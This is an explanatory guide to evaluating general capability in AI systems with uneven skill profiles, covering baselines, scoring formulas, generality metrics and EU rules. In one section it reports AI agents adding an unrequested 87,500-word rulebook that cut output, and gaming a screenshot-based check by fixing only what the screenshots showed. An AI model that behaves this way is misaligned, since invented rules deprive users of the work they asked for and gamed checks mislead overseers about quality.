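# How to detect general capability in AI systems with uneven skill profiles

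## What uneven skill profiles are and why they arise

An AI system has an uneven skill profile when its strengths and weaknesses are not the ones a person would have. It may write working software overnight and then fail a question that a child answers easily. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. It makes a system's general capability hard to judge, because an evaluator cannot infer much about its other abilities from its best or worst result.

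Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a current example of an uneven profile. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) describes giving it hard tasks in unrelated fields. From a single prompt, and with no public instructions that Mollick could find, it turned a small light-up keyboard into a games console and wrote six games for it. Asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and wrote a plan. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get that plan from a team of MBA students. The model also turned a notoriously hard literature course, which the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, into a website. Mollick checked the site and found no major errors. But the first version was, in Mollick's words, "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages", and the next was a children's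 game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it hadn't noticed either one itself, even though most people can tell within a page or two that a website is boring.

Mollick uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Mollick finds the remaining gaps harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Fable models have also made simple errors, though. *Fable Falls On Its Face*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, reported that Fable still could not count fingers.

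### Capability, performance and the human baseline

Evaluators distinguish capability, which is what a system can do under good conditions, from performance, which is the result it produced in a particular test with a particular setup. Fable's first performance on the Auden site was poor, but it had the capability to build a good site, since it did so after a few sentences of complaint. It seems to have lacked the separate capability of judging its own work.

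Evaluators mostly measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions meant to gauge one capability. GSM-8K, for example, contains more than eight thousand grade-school math word problems. A raw score means little until evaluators compare it with a human baseline, which is how a specified group of people scored on the same questions.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model scored 13.20, while people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average) of 3.5. This put the model (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41%, while people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which put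 it 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. The mathematics result is a spike, a skill far above the system's usual level relative to people, and the puzzle result is a valley, a skill far below it. A system's floor is the level it reaches in its weakest relevant skills.

How uneven a model looks depends a good deal on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as expert and the puzzle baseline only as human. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults instead, the mathematics spike would presumably be much taller, and the same model would look more jagged.

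People also have uneven skills. Most adults can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, a profile that looks strange if a pocket calculator is the standard. Morris and colleagues use the average of a human group as the reference. A model whose strengths and weaknesses follow the group's counts as smooth, even if it scores far above or below the group throughout, so a weakness that people share does not count as jaggedness. Morris and colleagues also compress the whole profile into a single number, a jaggedness index.

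By that test, some of Fable's failings are borderline. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes another of Mollick's projects, in which a large team of Fable agents built 328 animated 3D worlds in two days. Mollick then told them to stop building and polish the existing worlds. Over the next twelve days, the agents wrote themselves a rulebook of 204 sections and about 87,500 words, which nobody had requested, and output fell from hundreds of new worlds a day to about a dozen. Mollick commented that if building a bureaucracy disqualifies a system from general intelligence, many people fail as well. That seems fair. It is less human that none of the project's many AI critics and judges checked whether the procedure was still useful for the job. The same thing happened with a research paper that Fable wrote for Mollick. Fable responded to each criticism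 by adding another analysis and cut nothing, and the paper ended at 182 pages.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* traces it to the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their reasoning programs. The programs reasoned about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot controllers took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. A common explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over millions of years, so people do them without effort and underestimate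 how hard they are, whereas abstract reasoning is a more recent and less refined ability.

Moravec's paradox drew a fairly clear line between reasoning on one side and perception and movement on the other. Language models blurred that line because their skills were uneven within intellectual work itself. GPT-3, released in 2020, handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. The term "jagged" came from a September 2023 field experiment on management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues. They described a "jagged technological frontier", on which AI does some tasks easily while others that seem about as hard lie beyond it. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without. On a task chosen to lie outside it, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points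 less likely to reach a correct answer. So the consultants had trouble telling where the frontier lay, and they did worse when they misjudged it.

*Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dates the variant "jagged intelligence" to 25 July 2024. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it that day to describe models that solve complex mathematics problems but get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied within minutes to point out the earlier paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that it might have been the source. By April 2026 the phrase had appeared in general newspapers, including The Irish Times, in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026).

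### Why the profiles are uneven

The proposed causes mostly lie in how developers train these systems, and they are easiest to follow in the order in which training happens.

A large language model begins by learning to imitate text. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that a training program gives the model a passage with the last word missing, and the model assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to give the actual next word a higher probability. It repeats this across a vast body of text. The procedure doesn't weight a mistake by how foolish it would look to a person. Situations that recur constantly in the text shape the parameters a great deal, but if a situation never occurs there, however simple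 it is, the model can rely only on what carries over from other situations.

Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, built a model small enough for a reader to follow the whole process. It plays the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence using 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first sixteen symbols give the starting board, each later symbol shows which tile slides into the empty square, and the full stop marks the puzzle as solved. A conventional solving algorithm, the "teacher", produced a million of these sentences from randomly scrambled boards. Bhatia then trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, only on those sentences.

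The trained model solved 99.9% of random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 boards it had not seen before, it played exactly the teacher's moves. Of the other four, it failed on two and solved two by a different route. It could not have done this from memory, because the puzzle has 10,461,394,944,000 arrangements and the training set covered about 0.00001% of them.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same when given a board that was already solved. It assigned its initial wrong moves probabilities above 97%, so an evaluator looking for low confidence would not have detected these mistakes.

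The model fails on easy boards because its training examples almost never start from one. Most random boards need at least 30 moves to solve. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million random boards contains, on average, a third of one such board, and most likely none. Every training example passes through a nearly solved board just before it ends, so the model was trained on the last move a million times, but always at the end of a long game. It had almost certainly never been trained on an example that began with a nearly solved board. Bhatia notes that people show the reverse pattern, since a human learner masters the easy boards first.

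Bhatia's toy model was trained on far narrower data than any commercial system. The experiment shows that imitation and a gap in the training data are enough to produce expert play alongside a childish failure, but it doesn't establish that the same causes made Fable's website boring.

The rare cases were easy in the puzzle, but elsewhere they are the hard ones. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes research on multiplying larger numbers, which requires a model to store partial products and carried digits until it needs them. The more complex the problem, the less likely it is that the training text contained that exact problem. Two four-digit numbers can be paired in 81 million ways, so a model that has picked up patterns from examples without learning the procedure will soon meet pairs its examples don't cover. A case's frequency in the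 data seems to predict failure better than its difficulty for a person.

More training data raises an AI's average performance, but it may not even out the skill profile. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that it does. The model places every possible question along a line, with the right answer drifting up and down at random along it. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and makes the best possible estimate in between, so its error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. With 10 known points per unit of length, the gaps average 0.1, but a randomly chosen question falls in a gap averaging 0.2, because long gaps take up more of the line. Because of this effect, known as the inspection paradox, users run into larger errors than a list of the gaps would suggest. With 100 points per unit, both averages shrink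 tenfold, but the gaps remain just as unequal relative to one another. The model's main weakness is that it assumes known points fall at random, whereas developers who find a weak area can target it with new training data.

After learning by imitation, a model gets further training, much of it on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at each problem. A checker compares each mathematics answer with the known solution, or runs each piece of code against a set of tests, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Skills with a fast and reliable checker get an enormous amount of this practice, but no simple program can check whether a website is dull or a paper is too long. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may increase jaggedness by improving a model on specific tasks, though they have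 not tested this and propose that developers measure it. Commercial priorities probably add to the unevenness, since developers have concentrated on code and video, as Mollick points out.

Fable's agents ran into this hazard on a small scale. According to 凤凰网, they took "polish" to mean that a new version of a world had to beat the old one on twelve fixed screenshots, and teams soon began fixing whatever the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned the practice and the rulebook later expanded.

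Checkability broadly explains why Fable is strong in code and weaker in taste. It explains the business plan and the Auden scholarship less well, because Mollick rated both highly even though no program can mark them. Either skills gained on checkable tasks transfer more widely than this explanation assumes, or the text Fable learned to imitate already contained plenty of good plans and criticism.

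The deeper disagreement is about how far skill carries over. Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental. Bhatia's result supports only part of this, because the small model generalised very well to trillions of boards that resembled its training data but failed on a handful that did not.

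### Two opposite errors

People who are used to testing humans tend to assume that a system that excels at one task is also good at related ones. This is a decent assumption about people, because skill at one thing usually predicts skill at similar things. Mitchell argues that it fails for AI, and that exams written for humans hide the failure. A bar exam, for instance, is designed for candidates who have not memorised thousands of books. Bhatia's model scored 99.9% on fresh random boards, which looks like mastery, and another thousand random boards would almost certainly have supported that conclusion. Only a test aimed at cases that were rare in the training data, which an ordinary benchmark may well miss, revealed the weakness.

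The opposite error is to infer weakness from a valley. An evaluator who saw Bhatia's model only on the solved board would have wrongly concluded that it could not play at all, when it could play on nearly every other board. Valleys in leading systems can also close quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without rules or a stated goal, the best verified score was 0.51% in March 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Some of the early weakness came from the software around the models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got about 99% on the public games in July by changing only that software. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, also with a special setup, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

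Which error a person makes seems to go with temperament. *On Jaggedness* (2026) observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice closely tracks their overall view of AI. The connection isn't logically necessary, since a pessimist could argue that even AI's best work will change little.

Mistakes on easy tasks may put ordinary users off less than one might expect. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI to generate diagrams. The researchers planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output, on either easier or harder diagrams. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. However, participants were deciding whether to rely on a tool for one kind of task,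 which is a much narrower judgement than how capable a system is in general.

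## Deciding what would count as general capability

To judge whether a system with uneven skills is generally capable, an evaluator has to decide how much its weak skills should count against it. Published definitions of general capability differ mainly on this point. The decision can change whether a system qualifies, so the evaluator should make it before seeing any scores.

Suppose system A scores 60 out of 100 on each of five skills, while system B scores 95, 95, 90, 15 and 5. Both average 60, but they differ on other common summaries, such as the median (60 for A, 90 for B) and the minimum (60 for A, 5 for B).

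| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 36 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 17 |
| Minimum | 60 | 5 |
| Median | 60 | 90 |

These numbers are all valid, but for different kinds of work. This is easiest to see if each score is the chance of succeeding at a task that uses that skill.

The arithmetic mean suits work made up of separate tasks spread evenly over the five skills. A and B each complete about 60 out of 100 such tasks, so a manager who only counts finished tasks has no reason to prefer either.

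Some jobs need all five skills in turn and fail if any one step fails. For these, the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, is the better guide. System A has a 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, chance of completing such a job. System B's chance is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.6%, the same as for a system that scores 36 on every skill.

If the system can retry each step until it works, the harmonic mean is the right average. A needs 1/0.6 attempts per step on average, or about 8 for the whole job. B needs about 30, including 20 on its worst skill. Five steps divided by 30 attempts gives B's harmonic mean of 17%. This assumes that the system can tell when a step has failed. Fable couldn't tell that its website was boring, so extra attempts would probably not have helped until Mollick complained.

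The minimum is useful to someone who cannot predict which skill a job will need and wants to know the worst case. The median is the middle of the five scores, and B's is high because B is excellent at three of the five skills. An evaluator who wanted B to win could report the median without saying anything false.

### Ten abilities with equal weight

The best-known attempt to score general capability uses an ordinary average. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

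| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is divided into narrower ones that are scored separately. GPT-5's 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning came from deduction (2 out of 2), theory of mind (2 out of 2), planning (1 out of 1) and induction (2 out of 4). It scored 0 out of 1 for adaptation, which means working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. It also scored zero for memory storage, which includes tasks such as recalling an address from earlier in the day or summarising the end of a novel draft that the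 user shared the day before.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This should help the definition outlast any single benchmark, but two graders can reach different totals for the same system.

The weights are harder to defend. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weightings would be reasonable. Weights matter a great deal for an uneven system. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as expected performance over a whole environment of tasks, some of which may be more likely than others. If B's three strong skills each make up 30% of the work and its two weak ones 5% each, B's expected score is 85.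 A still scores 60, because its skills are all equal and weighting can't change their average.

Morris and colleagues point out that evaluators who rely on a map of human abilities may overlook skills that people don't have. They add that nobody has yet shown that an AI which passes tests of human cognition will do well at practical work.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and would then be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

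### Penalising imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this warning should be part of the score itself. The objection is to compensation: an ordinary average allows brilliance in one ability to make up for helplessness in another. The proposed replacement is a family of averages, in which n is the number of abilities and s₁ to sₙ are the scores:

AGIₚ = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

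The exponent p sets how much compensation the evaluator allows. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The formula therefore covers four of the five summaries in the first table. The final score is the average height of the curve between p = −1 and p = 1, which Fourati calls the area under the curve. System A scores 60 and system B about 37.

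Across the ten abilities, the measure gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. (Fourati starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the published total.) GPT-5's score is more than three times GPT-4's, but GPT-5 no longer appears to be past the halfway mark.

Much of the drop comes from a single zero, on memory storage. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. If Fourati had used one hundredth, it would have been about 39. No test of memory could distinguish a millionth from a hundredth, so this part of the result depends on a number chosen for convenience. Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. That raises the arithmetic mean from 58 to 61, but the geometric mean from 16 to about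 55.

The level at which the evaluator applies the formula also matters. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% if Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the narrower abilities within it, and to 5% if the mean is unweighted. Its auditory score falls from 60% to nearly zero because it got no marks for rhythm, musical judgement and phonetics, despite full marks for transcribing speech. Scoring this way seems too harsh for most purposes.

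Fourati's main argument for penalising imbalance is that mental abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one limits the whole system. This is plausible, but the penalty partly counts the same damage twice. If poor memory storage had held back GPT-5's mathematics, its mathematics score would already have been lower, yet it got full marks. The penalty is easier to justify for work that combines abilities, such as a project lasting several weeks, because tests of one ability at a time don't cover such work.

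The dispute is also about whether strengths can compensate for weaknesses. A system with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of its earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They consider them brittle and inefficient, and expect them to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But if a workaround succeeds at a particular job, the strength does compensate for the weakness there, and the arithmetic mean is more accurate. An evaluator can settle this by testing some whole jobs as well as separate abilities.

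Fourati offers one piece of outside evidence, a comparison with other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This evidence is weak because the percentages measure different things, and the scores would not have been so close if the puzzles had been slightly easier.

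The score depends heavily on which skills are included. In a second calculation, which used 17 ordinary benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% on Fourati's measure. None of the 17 tests whether a system can store new memories from one day to the next. The gap between this 67% and GPT-5's 24% therefore reflects differences between the two lists of skills more than differences between the models. Fourati warns against treating such a score as progress towards AGI when the list omits essential abilities.

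### Generality as a matter of difficulty

None of these summaries includes task difficulty. Bhatia's puzzle model was strange because it failed at the easiest tasks, whereas failing at hard ones is ordinary. Dhar and colleagues make the general point that a system that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same mean as one that fails only on the hardest, so no rule that uses only the mean can tell them apart.

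*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates two quantities that the phrase "general intelligence" combines. Capability is the level of difficulty that a system's successes reach. Generality is how consistently it succeeds on everything below that level. An assistant that can do only simple things, but can do all of them, has low capability and high generality.

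To calculate both, the evaluator first assigns each task a difficulty h, then finds ψ(h), the share of tasks at that difficulty which the system solves. The formulas are:

Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability (Ψ) is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. M is larger when the successes are on harder tasks. For a given capability, M is smallest when the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. In that case 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite.

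Three imaginary systems each solve 60% of a set of tasks overall. The tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 10, with the same number at each level.

| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Everything up to difficulty 6, nothing above | 6 | 0 | infinite |
| D | 60% of tasks at every difficulty | 6 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| E | Nothing below difficulty 4, everything above | 6 | 6.9 | 0.14 |

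For D, M is 0.6 × 10²/2 = 30, so the spread is √(60 − 36), or 4.9. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to +1, which puts C at +1, D at 0 and E at −1.

High generality makes a system predictable. If C solves a task, it will also solve every easier one, so a few tests near difficulty 6 are enough to find its limit. We can't infer from D's or E's success on one task that it will solve easier ones.

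The metric identifies specialists that an average would hide. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to results from 48 people and 12 computer programs on puzzles that involve continuing a series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series of that type and failed simple series of other types. People are not perfectly general either, since 13% of the 496 people who tried a set of 23 mazes did relatively worse on the easy ones.

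The weak point is the measure of difficulty, which the evaluator has to supply. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this by comparing two measures on the same 419 programs, each sorting the same 150 iris flowers into three species. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. By that measure, the more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. When they instead rated a flower by how many yes-or-no conditions a decision tree needed to classify it, the correlation was +0.11.

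The choice of difficulty measure is especially awkward for AI systems with uneven profiles. If the difficulty of a 15-puzzle board is the number of moves it needs, Bhatia's model resembles system E, since it failed on boards close to the solution and solved nearly all the long games. If difficulty is instead how rarely such boards started a game in the training data, the same results look much more like system C. A user can learn from the first measure whether human expectations about the model will hold, while the second would help a developer predict where it will fail. An evaluator who wants to know how jagged a system is relative to people needs a difficulty scale that comes from people.

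### A floor and a jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues prefer to treat the floor of a system's general capabilities as its level of progress towards AGI, and to describe the unevenness above that floor with the jaggedness index. They give no formula for the floor, but the simplest is the lowest score in the profile.

The index starts from a system's distances from the human average in standard deviations, known as z-scores. Morris and colleagues clip these at a limit C, for instance 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill cannot dominate the result:

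z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Here x is the system's score, and μ and σ are the human average and standard deviation. The index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores over N tasks:

J = √( Σ (z′ − mean z′)² / N )

Their worked example compares two generations of Google's Gemini on two tasks.

| Model | Mathematics z-score | Visual puzzle z-score | Mean | Index J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
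| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks. Its index is lower because it improved far more on the puzzles (from 41% to 75%) than on the mathematics (from 13.20 to 14.25). Morris and colleagues read this as a sign that Gemini's capabilities are becoming smoother, though they call the example simplified and don't endorse the two benchmarks.

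Two tasks are too few to support that conclusion about Gemini as a whole. With only two, the index is half the gap between their z-scores and adds no information beyond that gap. A third task, such as recalling last week's conversation, might have raised or lowered the index.

The maximum mathematics score also explains part of the fall. That score cannot go above 15, which is 2.50 human standard deviations above the average, and Gemini 3 Pro was already at 2.29. Its mathematics score could barely rise further, so the gap was bound to shrink if the puzzle score kept rising. Even a system with full marks on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because its z-scores would be 2.50 and 1.57. It would look jagged only because people's scores are distributed differently on the two tests.

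Even with many tasks, the index must be used with the floor, because it is zero for any system with a smooth profile, however weak the system is.

Most people would fail strict floors. Suppose AGI required at least average human ability in all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list. If the ten were independent, only one person in 1,024 would qualify. The true share would be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but surely still a minority. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a 100% score represents mastery of every tested ability, not merely a college degree. A floor well below the human average is easier to defend as a definition of general capability, and it would still exclude a system that cannot remember anything from the day before.

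### The legal test in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also needs a definition, because it imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) requires such a model to display "significant generality" and to be able to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It does not specify how many tasks are enough or how well the model must do them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these words. The Commission considers it unfeasible to list the required capabilities and instead uses an indicator that companies can check easily. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it, and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model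 with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ operations, and a model of that size is small by current standards. The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), from the law firm Orrick. It raised the threshold after concluding that the models below 10²³ among its examples were research projects by universities and non-profits, which the Act was not meant to cover.

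The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations, enough to meet the indicator. Widely competent models count as general-purpose even if they fall below it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the indicator as "not an absolute rule". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter to companies because the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

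This test sets far too low a bar to be informative for evaluators of leading systems. It identifies which companies have to document their models, and a crude indicator may be good enough for that. Specialised models are harder to classify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Act's strictest category should include ESM3, a protein-design model whose training took 10²⁴ operations. That category normally begins above 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Whether ESM3 is general at all depends on whether protein design counts as one task or many.

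The statute gives no way to count tasks. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. The model's use case could be social media, or it could be predicting the next token, the fragment of text it produces at each step. If broad uses like social media count, an encryption algorithm is more general-purpose than a language model, because more kinds of software rely on it.

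One proposal would replace the proxy with measurement. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2025) is an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A related paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes scoring models in four cognitive domains, including attention and quantitative reasoning, and combining the results into one measure of generality. The Commission has not adopted the proposal, but says in a footnote that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

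### What to write down before testing

An evaluator who has already seen the scores can nearly always find a respectable definition that gives the preferred answer. A short dated record, written before the first test, makes that much harder. It should settle these points:

- **The claim.** "Generally capable" is too vague to test. "Can do a junior analyst's work for a month without help" tells the evaluator which skills matter and whether a failure in one of them ruins the rest.
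- **The skills and their weights.** The record should list every skill and give a reason for its weight. Nobody should split, merge or drop a skill after the results arrive. If an evaluator divides one of B's strongest skills into two, B's average rises from 60 to 66 while B stays the same.
- **What is under test.** A bare model may have no lasting memory, while the same model with a notebook and a search tool may manage well. The comparison with people changes too if they can use a calculator or a search engine.
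- **The comparison group and the difficulty scale.** One human group should serve for every skill, or the record should explain why not.
- **The summary.** This includes the treatment of zeros and the limit on very high scores, since Fourati's geometric mean for GPT-5 can move from 16 to 39 on the first of these alone.
- **The floor, and enough questions to measure it.** Suppose the record requires at least 50 on each of the five skills. System A has a true score of 60 on all of them and ought to pass. With 25 questions per skill, bad luck would put at least one of its results below 50 about 57% of the time. With 100 questions per skill, that risk falls to about 8%.

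For the two systems at the start, a record might require a score of at least 50 on every skill because the job uses all five and nobody will check the work, in which case only A would pass. Another record might require at least 90 on any three skills because people will do the rest, and then only B would pass.

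## Choosing tasks that cover the range of skills

Once the record lists the skills, the evaluator has to choose tasks that test them. A poor choice can hide unevenness or make it appear where there is none.

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how uneven skills can stay hidden. In ARC Prize's table of results for 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on the first version of the test. Sonnet scores 83.9% on the second version and Inkling 81.7%, but on the third, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Differences in setup, which the table doesn't give, may explain part of that last gap. But an evaluator who had used only the first two versions would have judged the models about equally capable.

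Tasks create false unevenness when they differ in something besides the skill under test. If the arithmetic questions are typed and the geometry questions are photographs, a system that reads images badly will seem bad at geometry.

### Faculties, jobs or the steps of an attack

An evaluator can choose tasks based on human cognitive faculties, practical skills, or the steps of a particular harmful project.

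Cognitive faculties are basic mental abilities such as memory and attention. Psychologists have studied them for decades, so a list based on them is less likely to omit something important. People can also take the same tests as AI systems. The scores may explain failures on other tasks, since a system that cannot plan will probably do badly at any long job. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a list. These lists have the two drawbacks that Morris and colleagues raised: their link to practical work is mostly unproven, and they can miss abilities that people lack.

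Practical skills are the abilities needed for tasks people want done, such as fixing a software bug or booking a flight. Burnell and colleagues consider tests of whole tasks essential before anyone deploys a system for a particular purpose. These tests can expose failures that appear only when a task combines several skills. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising three chess endgames, repeating the request ten times with each model. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but often set up impossible positions. In one app, it was White's turn while Black was in check, which cannot happen in a legal game. The app had loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake.

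However, a failed job doesn't show which ability the system lacked. If the system's skills are uneven, success at fifty jobs is also weak evidence that it can do another. The jobs on the list will also tend to be paid work.

To test whether a system could carry out a harmful project, the evaluator lists the steps an attacker would have to take and tests each one. To steal files from a company, for example, the attacker has to get into the network, find the right machine, copy the data and avoid detection. The list is short and bears directly on danger, so the evaluator can ignore irrelevant weaknesses such as finger counting. But the evaluator has to guess the route. A system with unusual strengths may take a different one, and a human accomplice may supply any step the system can't manage. A low score on one step therefore shows only that the system can't complete that route alone.

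Cognitive faculties seem the best starting point for testing a claim of general capability, because they include abilities that nobody has yet found a way to sell or misuse. The task list should then include some whole jobs as a check.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten faculties.

| Faculty | What it covers |
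|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's own abilities and monitoring one's own thinking |
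| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching approach |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding well |

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on the other eight on the list. Unlike the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score, this list includes attention and metacognition as separate entries and leaves out speed.

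In the first of the evaluation's three stages, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, come in several formats and range from easy to hard for people. They should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results.

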